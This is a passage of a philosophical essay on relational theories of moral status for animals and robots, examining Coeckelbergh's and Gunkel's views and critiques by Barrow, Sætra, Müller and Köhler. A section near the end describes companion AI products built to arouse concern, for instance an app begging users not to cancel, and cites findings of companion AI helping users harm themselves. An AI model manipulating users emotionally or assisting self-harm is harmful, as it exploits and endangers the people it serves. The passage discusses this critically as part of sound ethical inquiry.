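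Coeckelbergh presents these indirect arguments as a way of working out the practical consequences of his earlier relational view, and says that they can stand alongside any arguments for direct standing. But in 2010 he had objected to indirect arguments because their reasons came only from the human side. They also assume that humans have direct standing, apparently because humans feel, play and doubt, and these are properties. Coeckelbergh noticed this and suggested treating the assumption as a working view of human beings, drawn from shared experience and open to revision. He has therefore added to the relational account without giving it up, but much of its practical guidance now comes from arguments that a Kantian or a utilitarian could accept.

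### When is an ascription right?

Suppose that Coeckelbergh is right about how people come to ascribe moral status. They might still ascribe it wrongly. Greek custom may explain why Odysseus could hang his slave girls without a qualm, but it doesn't make the hanging right. An argument from the way people ascribe status to the status a being has would need three steps:

1. Language, habits and similar conditions lead the members of a society to give a being a certain status.
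2. Whatever status these conditions lead people to give a being is the right one.
3. Therefore the being has that status.

Coeckelbergh would reject the second step, because he says that some ascriptions are better than others. But without that step, his account of the conditions provides no way to identify the better ones.

In his review, Gunkel defends Coeckelbergh by stressing that the book doesn't aim to give a better description of moral reality, and so doesn't compete with Singer's or Regan's theory. That is a fair answer if Coeckelbergh only wants to understand how people think about status. But he also criticises how people treat animals, which requires reasons why one way of treating them is better than another.

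Ted Benton, in his review of *Growing Moral Relations*, thinks that those reasons can't come from a shared form of life because "our" form of life is too contradictory. It includes pet dogs, chickens in intensive farms, foxes that people hunt for pleasure and birds that they feed through the winter out of compassion. Someone who consults existing practice will find support for both kindness and cruelty. Coeckelbergh also faults virtue ethics because the right way to treat a being must be "at least partly related to something about that entity". Benton finds it hard to see how a thoroughly relational account like Coeckelbergh's can meet the same requirement. He thinks people can have a different relationship with a dog than with a grasshopper partly because of what dogs and grasshoppers are like.

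Swart makes a similar point about circuses. Keeping lions in a circus seems morally different from keeping dogs in one, even if a trainer has tamed her lion as far as lions allow and lives as closely with it as with her dogs. Swart thinks the difference depends on the animals' biology. He wants relations to complement properties rather than replace them.

In 2013 Coeckelbergh argued that people must judge ascriptions of moral standing case by case, using the experience of those involved, and that no theory of properties can settle the matter beforehand. In 2021 he added an idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw moral theory as a method for solving problems people face together. On this view, experience teaches societies that some ways of living are bad for them. His example is that people have learned to respect at least some animals more than they used to.

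But to call this learning rather than just change, Coeckelbergh has to say what people got wrong before. The obvious answer is that they ignored the animals' pain. He can accept this, because he allows properties to count as they appear to people within their relationships, and appearances can improve. A fish on a hook may seem calm to an angler until a biologist shows him that fish learn to avoid places where they were hurt. The angler then sees the fish differently, though neither he nor the biologist knows the fish apart from all experience. This is a good reply to the charge that Coeckelbergh has no way of correcting mistakes. It also brings him close to Singer, because the fish's pain is now the reason for treating it better.

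The reviewers also worry about what happens while moral relations are growing. Swart fears that people who learn by experiment may discover what was valuable only after they have destroyed it, so he recommends precaution and some distance. Coeckelbergh's later argument from doubt partly addresses this concern. Benton complains that talk of growth and adaptation ignores how urgent the problems are, since a chicken in an intensive farm will be dead long before society's form of life has changed.

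Such a chicken is also a stranger to nearly everyone who might help it. Coeckelbergh's solution is moral imagination, by which he proposes that people should give a being indirect standing if they can imagine having a relationship with it or feeling empathy for it. The chicken would then have indirect standing. But a child can imagine a relationship with a teddy bear just as easily, so Coeckelbergh still needs a reason why imagination should count for more with the chicken than with the teddy bear.

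## How does Gunkel put the encounter before the question of what a thing is?

David Gunkel has written three books about the status of machines. He asked whether a machine could be a moral agent or a moral patient in *The Machine Question* (2012), whether robots can and should have rights in *Robot Rights* (2018), and whether a robot is a person or a thing in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). In each book he reviews the available answers, finds them all unsatisfactory and concludes that the question is flawed. His alternative comes from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that people are responsible for others before they know what those others are.

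### Can robots have rights, and should they?

In *The Other Question*, a talk on the same subject as *Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2019) begins with people who don't want to discuss robot rights. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea "fairy tale stuff", and the philosopher Luciano Floridi thought it irresponsible to speculate about such things when there were more pressing problems. Gunkel replies that declaring a question unthinkable only protects existing orthodoxies. But Sharkey and Floridi were mostly talking about priorities, and someone can find a question meaningful without wanting to spend time on it.

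Gunkel separates the question of whether robots can have rights, which depends on what robots are, from the question of whether they should have them, which depends on what people ought to do. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality slip from "is" to "ought" without explaining how one could follow from the other. Gunkel therefore doesn't assume that what robots are settles how people should treat them, and he considers all four combinations of yes and no answers to the two questions.

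Some people think that robots cannot and should not have rights, usually because they see technology as a means to human ends. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they come to act. Gunkel objects that this conflicts with studies of how people interact with robots, which find that people can't help liking some robots even when they know the robots are machines. But Johnson can accept those studies, because they are evidence about people, who also grow fond of other machines, such as old cars.

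Others think that robots can have rights, or soon will be able to, and should get them when they qualify. Gunkel's example is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, though Goertzel wrote only, in 2002, that the morality of AI programs was not yet a serious issue but would become one when they equalled human intelligence. Gunkel objects that people who hold this view postpone the decision and derive an "ought" from an "is". Postponing it seems reasonable if people owe today's robots nothing. The second objection is mistaken, because the first premise of the property-based argument is a moral one, and Hume was objecting to people who leave such a premise out.

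The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people could define robots as moral patients and may even be able to build robots that meet current standards for being one. She argued in 2016 that this doesn't make it necessary or desirable to do either. Gunkel replies that people would then have to give up robot companions and avoid growing attached to robots. He also thinks that anyone who treats robots as servants whatever their capacities risks legitimising a new kind of slavery. This second charge is serious only if the robots can be wronged, and Bryson could avoid it by advising people not to build robots of that kind, since doing without robot companions seems a small loss compared with slavery.

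The remaining position is that robots cannot have rights but should have them, meaning that they lack whatever would normally qualify a being for rights, but the law should protect some of them anyway. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, observed in 2012 that robots were far less complex than animals, but that people already treated some of them very differently from toasters. Social robots imitate signs that people associate with feelings, and people respond to them much as they respond to animals. Darling thinks that people who have to treat robots decently are more likely to stay decent in other dealings, and Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, compare her argument with Kant's about cruelty to animals. Gunkel objects that moral decisions would then follow people's interests and emotions, and that robots would get rights only because of how humans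 feel.

This objection is awkward for Gunkel, because he also wants moral status to depend on relations with humans. He needs an obligation that comes from the other being rather than from the feelings of whoever responds to it, and he thinks Levinas provides one.

### Levinas on the face

A woman who lives alone hears a knock at the door one night. She has to respond before she knows who is there or what he wants, and even lying still with the light off is a response. On Levinas's view, she is already responsible for this person, although she knows nothing about him.

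Levinas uses "the other" to mean this person insofar as he is more than anything she can know or think about him. If she opens the door and finds a neighbour, she may know his job and his politics, but he can still surprise her. Levinas calls the way he confronts her "the face". It doesn't mean the shape of his nose or an expression she could photograph, and he could confront her this way with only his voice through the door. Mersch explains in *Countenance—Mask—Avatar* that a face in this sense is an opening to the other, not an image that someone could animate at will.

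Levinas holds that the face calls a person's freedom into question. Before the knock, the woman could sleep or read as she liked. Now whatever she does will either help someone or fail him. She never agreed to this responsibility, and she can't cancel it by deciding that he is none of her business.

Putting the encounter first gives the problem of other minds a different role. A follower of Singer wants evidence about what another being feels. For Levinas, our inability to see into another person's mind is part of what makes that person other, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel conclude that this inability makes ethics possible. But it can't be enough to create an obligation, since we can't see inside a locked box either, and we owe the box nothing.

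The knock might also turn out to be a branch hitting the door. The woman was right to get up and look, because the knock gave her a reason to find out what was there. Once she has seen the branch, she can go back to bed, because whether she owes anyone anything depends on what she finds. A property theorist can accept this. A follower of Levinas could say that the branch never faced her, but she couldn't tell this from the sound.

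### Deriving "is" from "ought"

Gunkel's use of Levinas can be set out in steps:

1. People who meet another being have to respond before they know what it is.
2. In responding, they treat it as someone who matters or as something to use.
3. Afterwards they identify properties in it that justify their response.
4. Therefore its moral status depends on the encounter and the response, not on properties that people found beforehand.

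Gunkel thinks the obligation comes first, both in time and in importance. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, most Western moral theories derive how people ought to treat a thing from what it is. They say the relational approach reverses this, treating the thing's properties as an outcome of the encounter.

Gunkel is more fairly read as making a claim about the order in which people arrive at their views than as claiming that an "ought" can entail an "is". That entailment would be logically no better than the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume criticised. If "people ought to spare this fish" entailed "this fish feels pain", then "this fish feels no pain" would entail that people have no duty to spare it, which is a moral conclusion drawn from a fact.

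That claim is often plausible. A family that has taken in a stray dog may start noticing how clever he is, though they never wondered before whether strays were clever. But people sometimes learn about a being before they change how they treat it, as the angler did when the biologist told him about his fish. And if the fish feels pain, it felt pain before the angler gave it any thought. Gunkel's reversal works for categories such as "pet" and "livestock", which people create by how they treat animals, but not for pain.

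The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that Gunkel is probably right to put the encounter first, but argues that mental properties still help to determine which treatment is appropriate. Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the relational approach a disguised form of the property-based one, because how people relate to a being depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to discard properties, only to give them a different function. Like Kant, they hold that people know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. They suggest that the property-based approach may instead be a disguised form of the relational one, because its supporters mistake an effect of social interaction for its cause.

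This doesn't answer Nyholm, who asked what makes a way of treating someone appropriate, not what causes people to adopt it. The appeal to Kant doesn't help either. If people know only appearances, that applies to relationships as much as to properties, so it gives no reason to prefer relationships.

The last step of Gunkel's argument is also ambiguous. Gunkel says that moral status depends on how the other confronts people and on how they "decide, in the face of the other, to respond". According to Levinas, the woman who ignores the knock has failed her visitor. But if the visitor's status depended on her decision, she could remove that status by ignoring the knock, and would then have failed nobody. Gunkel needs Levinas's version, because otherwise his account would make moral status as capricious as he says Darling's does.

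### Must a face be human?

Levinas was writing about human beings. In an interview published in 1988, he said he was unsure whether a snake could have a face. Derrida complained that Levinas still saw animals as Descartes had, as machines without speech. So Gunkel can't simply cite Levinas in support of responsibility to robots.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that the restriction to humans conflicts with Levinas's own theory. Their reasoning amounts to this:

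1. According to Levinas, responsibility for the other comes before any decision about what the other is.
2. Anyone who rules that only humans have faces has made such a decision in advance.
3. Therefore nobody who accepts Levinas's theory can rule that only humans have faces.

This is a good argument against a rule set in advance. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also cite the philosopher Matthew Calarco, who thinks that since nobody knows where the face begins and ends, people have to allow that anything might take on a face. But the argument doesn't show that any animal or robot has ever done so. Levinas could have said that he excluded nothing in advance, and that only humans had confronted him in this way.

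For animals, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can appeal to the experience of being looked back at, which Derrida described having with his cat. Most people who have cornered a frightened animal will recognize it. This experience is harder to claim for robots. If, as Mersch says, a face is not an image that someone can animate at will, then a robot's big eyes don't amount to a face, since engineers chose them for their effect on people. Levinas's other also interrupts a person's absorption in herself, whereas a manufacturer designs a companion robot to please its owner. The robot might still disturb its owner, for example if she hesitates to switch it off, but she could reasonably wonder whether the robot or its designer had moved her.

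Toivakainen also starts from Levinas in *Machines and the face of ethics*. He argues that human beings always find themselves in a world that already has ethical meaning, and that Gunkel misrepresents their relation to artefacts.

Gunkel calls his approach "Levinas against Levinas", and says it can succeed only by working against the human-centredness of Levinas's own writings. This is a fair reply to the charge of misreading Levinas, since Gunkel doesn't claim to follow him faithfully. It also means that Gunkel needs his own reason for thinking that a robot can face anyone, and the openness Calarco recommends is only a reason not to rule it out.

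### How animals gain and lose a face

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel ask under what conditions a particular animal can take on a face for someone, because asking whether an animal has a face would turn the face into one more property to look for.

Companionship is one such condition. Donna Haraway asks whether animals can play or work, where Bentham asked whether they can suffer. She describes a person and a dog as becoming who they are through their dealings with each other, so neither exists as a partner beforehand. On this view, someone who trains with her dog every day learns to respond to him in particular, not to dogs in general.

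Names also affect how people treat animals and each other. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point out that farmers often forbid their children to name animals meant for slaughter, because a family will find it hard to eat a pig called Wilbur. The Nazis replaced the names of Jewish prisoners in concentration camps with numbers, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel see as part of the process that made it possible to abuse and kill the prisoners.

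Both examples show that names affect how people behave, but not that a name gives anyone moral standing. The prisoners had the same claim not to be killed after the guards numbered them, and numbering them was wicked partly because it helped the guards ignore that claim. The farmer's rule also suggests that he expects a name to make his children notice something about the pig that he would rather they overlooked.

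General words can have a similar effect. An English speaker raises a pig and eats pork, and the change of word makes it easier to forget the animal. Derrida objected even to the phrase "the animal", because it groups all creatures except humans together and contrasts them with humanity. He coined the word *animot*, a pun on the French words for "animals" and "word", to remind readers that the category is a human invention. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think that the buildings, machines and vocabulary of an industrial farm together keep any animal's face from appearing.

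Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that their analysis doesn't by itself imply that farmers should have more personal relationships with their animals, though it could support a larger argument that they should. As an example of animals gaining moral standing, they report that India had recently declared dolphins to be "non-human persons" with rights to life and liberty. They point to the long history of people watching, studying and naming dolphins, and to the declaration itself, which they think changed the dolphins' moral standing. A property theorist would instead defend the declaration by citing the dolphins' intelligence and social life.

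They write that the ground of the dolphins' rights is "gradually revealed and constructed". If people found out what dolphins are like by spending time with them, then the dolphins deserved protection before anyone gave it to them, which would not be true if people constructed the ground of those rights. The research on dolphin intelligence fits the idea of discovery better, since biologists discovered, rather than created, the individual whistles dolphins use to call each other.

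### Persons and things

In *Person, Thing, Robot*, Gunkel attacks a more general division, in which Western morality and law sort everything into persons, who have rights, and things, which persons own and use. He traces this division to Greek philosophy, Roman law and Christianity, and thinks people have mistaken a local tradition for a universal truth. Robots don't fit the division well, because they are manufactured objects that talk to people and have a social presence.

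Gunkel examines several ways of fitting robots into the categories of person and thing. A robot might be a natural person if it had a quality such as consciousness, but it is hard to decide which quality matters and to detect it. It might instead be a legal person, like a corporation, which needs only recognition by the law. Lawyers disagree about whether recognising robots would do more good than harm, and Gunkel thinks neither side can prove its forecasts right. Or a robot might be both person and thing, like a slave in ancient Rome. Roman law classed slaves as property but let them manage some of their master's assets, known as the *peculium*, and a robot could do the same for its owner. Gunkel objects that the Romans punished slaves who committed crimes, and nobody knows how to punish a robot. He also fears that talk of robot slaves would encourage people to think like masters.

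Gunkel then uses deconstruction, Derrida's method for taking apart pairs of concepts in which one ranks above the other. He doesn't want to promote robots from things to persons, because that would leave the ranking in place. He draws on Heidegger's example of a hammer, which a carpenter at work treats as equipment and someone who stops to examine it treats as an object to describe. On Gunkel's reading, both have turned the hammer into an object for a human subject. He calls what people encounter before they do this the "Thing", and he thinks its moral and legal situation depends on how it stands in relation to them and how they respond to it.

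This is a good criticism of anyone who thinks that whatever is not a person is a mere thing, but many property theorists don't think that. DeGrazia and Millum give sentient animals moral status without calling them persons, and on a scalar view there can be any number of levels of moral status. The law can be flexible too, since a corporation can own land and sue but can't marry. Legislators could likewise give robots a few rights or duties without abandoning the concept of a person. They would have to rely on uncertain forecasts, but they do that with most laws.

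### Where Coeckelbergh and Gunkel differ

In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that they largely agree on what a relational approach is but come to it from partly different directions. Both think questions about the status of robots are partly about the humans who decide them. Both have also looked for alternatives outside modern Western thought. Coeckelbergh has considered what it would mean to build a robot for a culture shaped by Ubuntu, an African tradition in which people become persons through other people, and Gunkel has drawn on indigenous traditions that treat machines as kin.

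Gunkel starts from otherness, asking whether a robot could be an other in Levinas's sense. He criticises theories that exclude machines before anyone has met one. Coeckelbergh has put less emphasis on the standing of machines, and starts from what he calls conditions of possibility, such as language and technology.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh differ on what happens when a farm worker encounters a pig. According to Gunkel's version of Levinas, the pig can interrupt her routine and make her responsible for the animal, whatever she had thought about pigs before. According to Coeckelbergh, the word "livestock", the automatic feeders and the customs of her trade have already shaped what she sees when she looks at the pig. *Facing Animals* combines the two ideas, using the conditions Coeckelbergh describes to explain why animals on industrial farms so seldom appear to have a face in Levinas's sense.

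The idea that responsibility begins with the face is hard to combine with the idea that a shed's design can keep a pig's face from appearing. Together they imply that a farmer can reduce his workers' responsibilities by changing the design of the shed. Gunkel could avoid this by saying that the pig makes a claim on the workers even if they never notice it. But then the pig's claim would exist before anyone responded to it, and Gunkel would have to explain where the claim comes from, if not from something about the pig.

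## Do Coeckelbergh and Gunkel make standing depend on human attitudes?

A worker on an industrial farm walks past a pig without noticing it. If the pig has standing only once someone responds to it, the worker owes it nothing, and neither does anyone else who hasn't noticed it. Many critics think Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view has consequences like this. But standing could depend on human attitudes in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, which holds on any theory, people's judgments about which beings have standing depend on what they believe and feel. In the stronger sense, people's responses give a being its standing, so it would have none if they responded differently.

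Some of what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel write fits either sense. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* quotes Coeckelbergh as saying that the status of AIs "will be ascribed by human beings", and a property theorist could agree with that. But in their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that people confer moral status according to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". To confer something is to give it, so the critics have some reason to attribute the stronger claim to them.

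### Do humans still decide?

Gunkel complains that in older moral theories humans write the test for moral status and then act as "judge and jury" over who passes. Barrow thinks his own approach leaves them in the same position:

1. On Gunkel's approach, a being's standing depends on its relationship with the people who meet it.
2. Those people decide whether to have the relationship and what it amounts to.
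3. Therefore humans still decide who has standing.

A family can choose whether to name a robot and let it join them in the evenings or leave it in its box, but the robot has no such choice. Barrow quotes Coeckelbergh making a similar complaint about Gunkel, who wants to end human domination but still "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, makes the charge more precise by distinguishing two kinds of anthropocentrism. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans count, or count far more than anything else. Axiological anthropocentrism is the view that anything can count, but only because humans value it. Sætra accepts that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the ethical kind, but he thinks they have adopted the axiological kind. He argues that Gunkel's objection to Darling also applies to Gunkel,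 and that the relationships Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe are one-sided. Writers on care and on animals usually mean a relationship in which both parties take part, whereas Coeckelbergh and Gunkel ask how people perceive a robot and leave out what goes on inside it.

Coeckelbergh can accept much of this for his later arguments about indirect standing because they rest on the value robots have for humans, as *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* explains. Accepting it is more awkward for Gunkel, who wants the obligation to come from the robot.

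The best reply is that nobody, including Singer, can judge from outside a human point of view. Sætra mentions that some philosophers think this, and suggests that relational theorists could call their position "weak anthropocentrism". But this answers only half of the objection. Every theory relies on human judgment, but only a theory like Gunkel's seems to make a judgment about standing true because people make it. A doctor who looks at an X-ray decides whether a leg is broken, but her decision doesn't break it. Likewise, a follower of Singer can judge whether a pig suffers, but his conclusion doesn't determine whether it does. If people's responses confer standing, however, people can't be wrong about who has it.

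Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that humans "need not be the moral reference point", because recognition can be mutual. A dog can recognise its owner, but recognising someone takes a mental capacity that an oyster or a simple robot may not have, so basing standing on mutual recognition would bring back a test for properties.

### A society that makes no mistake

In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) reduces the relational view to the principle that something has moral status if I feel responsible for it. Müller likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with respect. By this principle his pencils have moral status, which he thinks is close to absurd. It would be no less absurd if a whole society worshipped pencils, or if its members had thought carefully about whether they wanted to feel responsible for them.

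It is more worrying if people's attitudes can also take standing away. Müller remarks that nobody would conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, gives the example of slave owners who harden themselves to the suffering of their slaves. As an argument:

1. A being has standing only if the people around it respond to it as someone who matters.
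2. Slave owners don't respond to their slaves in this way.
3. Therefore the slaves have no standing, at least in relation to their owners, who make no mistake in ignoring them.

*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter criticising the social-relational approach, objects that it makes standing depend on human recognition and leaves out AI systems that aren't social. On this approach, a fish in a lake that nobody has ever visited would have no standing. Or suppose two AI systems could suffer equally, and one chats with customers while the other checks freight schedules. Only the first would have standing, though chatting has nothing to do with how much either suffers.

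Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the charge of relativism by saying that moral status is a stable social fact, not a matter of what individuals want. This answer helps if one slave owner is crueller than his neighbours, because his private contempt can't remove a status that the rest of his society has established. But it makes things worse if his society agrees with him, since the low status of slaves is then a stable social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that only some statements about moral status will make sense within a given linguistic community, but an early abolitionist was right even though he may well have sounded senseless to his neighbours.

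Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could say instead that a relationship is enough for standing but not necessary. Müller finds it hard to see how people's attitudes could give a being moral status if they couldn't also take it away. But officials who can grant citizenship to an immigrant can't necessarily take it from someone who has it by birth. On this view, though, slaves would have standing because they can suffer, so the property-based account would explain standing in all the hardest cases.

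Köhler suggests a repair that still relies on people's responses. He compares standing with colour, which on one theory depends on how things would look to normal observers in good light. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red to them. Similarly, a being could have standing because it would arouse moral concern in people who engaged with it fairly, which for Köhler means honestly and without preconceptions that distort their response. The hardened slave owner's indifference wouldn't count. The fish would have standing if a fair-minded visitor to the lake would feel concern for it. Köhler thinks this is a plausible reading of what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel mean.

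The repair works, but it gives up a good deal. The fish has standing even if nobody has met it, so its standing doesn't come from any relationship it is in. The repair also requires a way to identify which preconceptions distort our responses, and Köhler admits that doing this without circularity will be a challenge. If the slave owner's response is distorted because he ignores the slaves' suffering, then their suffering determines their moral standing.

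The objection defeats a view on which standing requires the actual concern of other people. On that view, a society that has no concern for some people makes no mistake about their standing, whereas the victims of a society that misapplies a test for properties can at least point out its mistake.

### When two people respond differently

A group of soldiers grew so attached to a military robot called Boomer that they gave it two medals and a funeral. Barrow imagines someone who knows nothing of its exploits and sees only one of many identical machines. Suppose this person is a mechanic who wants to strip Boomer for parts. According to Barrow, a relational theorist has to say that the soldiers and the mechanic are both right about Boomer's status, and so can't tell anyone what to do with it. He raises the same problem about Jibo, a family robot whose makers advertised it as something between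 a thing and a member of the family. He asks on what grounds the family could condemn a stranger who mistreats Jibo but has no connection to it or to them.

Barrow concludes that the approach leads to extreme relativism, the view that no moral judgment is objectively correct. Müller agrees and adds that this would rule out moral progress. It would also leave a defender of robots with no answer to someone who says that robots have no moral status "for us".

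Gunkel's answer is ethical pluralism. He and Coeckelbergh take the idea from Charles Ess, who thinks cultures can share norms while interpreting and applying them differently. For example, two families may both believe in honouring the dead, one by burial and the other by cremation. They also cite Robert Scott, who thinks people can still have standards under relativism, but have to set them together and keep renewing them.

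Barrow, following the philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas, replies that pluralists normally begin with several basic values, while Gunkel rejects any criterion fixed in advance. If Gunkel supplied a principle for deciding between the soldiers and the mechanic, he would be fixing a criterion in advance, which he criticises others for doing, but without such a principle he would return to relativism.

Barrow is right that pluralism doesn't settle the dispute. The soldiers and the mechanic may both believe in honouring fallen comrades but disagree about whether Boomer was one. The appeal to social facts works better here than it did with slavery, because if their army had a settled custom of burying its robots, the mechanic would be breaking it. But people tend to ask for guidance about robots because customs haven't settled.

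Property theorists also disagree among themselves, about newborns and crabs. Barrow underrates this disagreement when he says that their accounts guide action because a being either has the property or lacks it. A cook who is sure that lobsters have standing may still not know how much trouble she must take over one. Her advantage is that she and her opponents can look for evidence on the question that divides them, such as whether lobsters feel pain.

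Boomer's case has a solution that doesn't require Boomer to be a moral patient. Müller suggests that the things people care about have a "derived moral status", which amounts to Coeckelbergh's argument from attachment. The mechanic therefore has a reason to leave Boomer alone, at least until after the funeral, but he owes this to the soldiers.

### Products that ask for concern

Köhler describes an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen spent about a quarter of an hour with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a person in another room was secretly controlling. They chatted and played a game, and Robovie asked for a hug. Then an adult ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler thinks anyone in the child's place would probably feel distress for Robovie, and that the feeling lingers even in people who know someone is controlling it.

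Suppose a company sells a companion app that sends its user messages begging her not to cancel her subscription because it will be lonely without her. If arousing concern is enough for standing, the company can give its own product standing by designing it to arouse concern, and so put the customer under a duty to keep paying.

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that people often respond morally to the wrong things, and that the makers of social AI increase this risk by designing it to display the traits and forms of interaction that matter between humans. It concludes that people need some further basis for distinguishing relationships in which they ascribe moral status properly from those in which they ascribe it improperly. The 2026 chapter also lists the potential for exploitation among its objections.

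Companion products can do harm. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from conversations with companion AI that identified six kinds of harmful behaviour, including helping users to harm themselves. It also cites Muldoon and Parke, who speak of "cruel companionship" because these products promise intimacy while ruling out real reciprocity. This evidence gives governments a reason to restrain the makers. It bears on whether the products have standing only by showing that a user's feelings can tell her little about what she is talking to.

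Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't address this objection in their 2025 chapter. Köhler's idea of fair engagement would give them an answer, since an encounter that depends on deception isn't honest. They could also point out that engineers can fool anyone, including a follower of Singer who hears a robot scream convincingly. *Dangerous liaisons* says that social AI is a problem for trait-based accounts too. But when the follower of Singer discovers that the scream came from a loudspeaker, she learns that she was wrong about the robot. If her concern had been enough to give the robot standing, she would have learned only what caused it.

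However, something can be designed to arouse concern and still warrant it. A baby probably cries as it does because crying gets adults to come, but they are right to come because the baby, unlike the app, is hungry.

### Do properties come back?

Hunger is a property of the baby, and Sætra thinks relational theorists can't keep such properties out. His charge that their approach is a disguised form of the property-based one can be put as a dilemma:

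1. In an encounter, what matters is either the properties a being really has or those it appears to have.
2. If real properties matter, such as the capacities needed for a mutual relationship, the account is property-based.
3. If apparent properties matter, then anything people treat as human-like can have standing, including a child's security blanket.
4. Therefore the account is either property-based or absurd.

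His other example is the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. He finds a similar difficulty with Paro, the robot seal. A nursing home resident who has grown close to one Paro might owe something to that robot and nothing to the others. If every Paro counts morally because people could grow close to it, then the capacity to attract affection has become property P.

Coeckelbergh replies that properties count as they appear within a social setting. This answers the volleyball example, because what one man imagines on his own is not a social fact, but it doesn't answer Müller's example of a society that worships pencils.

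Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also reply that people cite a being's properties only afterwards, to justify how they already treat it. This doesn't explain why people change their minds. Köhler gives the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot with a name and an expressive face. He says that people respond to it warmly, but lose any inclination to give it moral status when they learn that it is little more than a chatbot with a face. If the properties were only an excuse, people could find another one, but they withdraw their concern because they had thought it had a mind.

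The 2026 chapter concludes that moral status should depend on properties, especially cognitive ones such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. It recommends criteria that don't depend on species, so an octopus or a machine could qualify. But newborns have little of any of these four properties. If these are necessary for moral status, its criteria exclude newborns, whereas a relational account would at least protect those whom somebody loves. Sætra's objection is a good one, but it doesn't make it any easier to decide which properties should count.

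### More than two parties

In the bachelor's thesis *Reframing the Moral Status Question*, Beyer (2024) criticises Coeckelbergh for treating relations as holding between two parties, when people now live among webs of sensors, smart doorbells and virtual assistants. A family that talks to an assistant in the kitchen is dealing with a microphone, software on distant computers and a company that may change the software overnight. If the assistant's standing depends on the family's relationship with it, we need to specify what counts as the assistant. Beyer proposes considering the relations within whole networks. Müller starts from a similar observation but concludes, more sceptically, that real AI systems typically contain no individual that could have moral status.

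The criticism applies more to Gunkel's face-to-face encounter than to Coeckelbergh's account. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of his 2010 article on robot rights, Coeckelbergh described both humans and robots as "relational entities" whose identity depends on their relations with others. He thought that living with intelligent robots changes who people are. His account of how language and society shape an encounter also involves many more than two parties, so he can accept the web without changing much.

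But the web of relations doesn't make it easier to decide who has standing. A pig has relations with the farmer who feeds it, the inspector who checks the shed, the shopper who buys the pork and the other pigs in its pen. A theorist who lists them all has more relations to weigh but still doesn't know which ones matter. A being can also be treated as badly by a whole network as by one person, as slaves were.

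Relational accounts have a problem identifying the individual, but so do other accounts. Someone who thinks that a chatbot might feel pain also has to say whether the pain would belong to the program or to a single conversation, a question that doesn't arise for a pig.

### Can a relational account avoid the question of minds?

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel recommend their approach partly because it avoids the problem of other minds. Köhler uses "minimalism" for views meant to avoid this problem. A minimalist gives a sufficient condition for moral status without taking a position on what minds are or who has one. People must be able to check the condition without knowing whether a being has a mind, and it must give plausible verdicts without assumptions about minds. Köhler argues that the relational approach can't meet both demands.

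Köhler tests it on two cases adapted from Ned Block. The first is Blockhead, a creature that behaves exactly like a particular human because a chip inside it lists a response to everything that could happen to that human. Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush them both, one should obviously save the human. In the second case, each person on Earth acts as one neuron, phoning other people according to a list of instructions, and together they control a robot body that acts like a person. Someone who thinks this system has no mind will readily shut it down to save a human life. If a philosopher then convinces her that it has a mind like her own, she faces a terrible choice, even though the system behaves as it did before.

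Köhler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's judgments about moral status tend to follow their judgments about minds.
2. A plausible account of moral status has to explain this.
3. The best relational explanation is that a response doesn't count if it comes from seeing a mind where there is none.
4. Nobody can apply this rule without assumptions about which beings have minds.
5. Therefore a plausible relational account doesn't avoid the question of minds.

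Coeckelbergh could reply that these judgments come from a Cartesian culture that divides the world into minds and mere things. Köhler allows that someone might discredit them this way, but he sees no good reason to give them up. The Shinto idea that objects can have spirits isn't such a reason. A person who greets a robot because she thinks it may have a spirit is crediting it with something like a mind, so her response fits Köhler's pattern.

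Forests and rivers are better counterexamples. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that the usual tests for consciousness or rationality don't apply to them, and many people think they deserve moral consideration. Köhler grants that one kind of moral regard for a magnificent oak may have nothing to do with minds. He answers that this doesn't help the case for robots, because people's concern for robots does depend on seeing a mind in them. The oak might also matter in the way the Mona Lisa does, without anyone being able to wrong it.

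Köhler's argument refutes the claim that relational accounts can avoid the question of which beings have minds, but it doesn't refute every relational account. Someone could hold that relationships affect the standing of beings with minds and leave it to others to find out which beings those are. Property theorists who appeal to sentience have to find this out too, and Köhler's argument doesn't help them do it.

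Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that they never meant to offer a rule for who has standing. Showler (2024), in *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, describes relational theorists as preferring "other modes of reflection and critique" to attributing status by properties. On this reading, most of the objections don't apply to Coeckelbergh. But in their 2025 chapter, he and Gunkel say that the standing of robots and AI "can and should be determined by the roles they occupy" in human society. This is a rule for who has standing, and it would do very little for pigs, whose role in human society is to be raised for food.

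## Do people grant standing because of relationships?

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that people first respond to a being and only afterwards cite its properties. This is a claim about how people behave, so psychologists can test it by changing people's relationship with a being and seeing whether they then think the being matters more or less.

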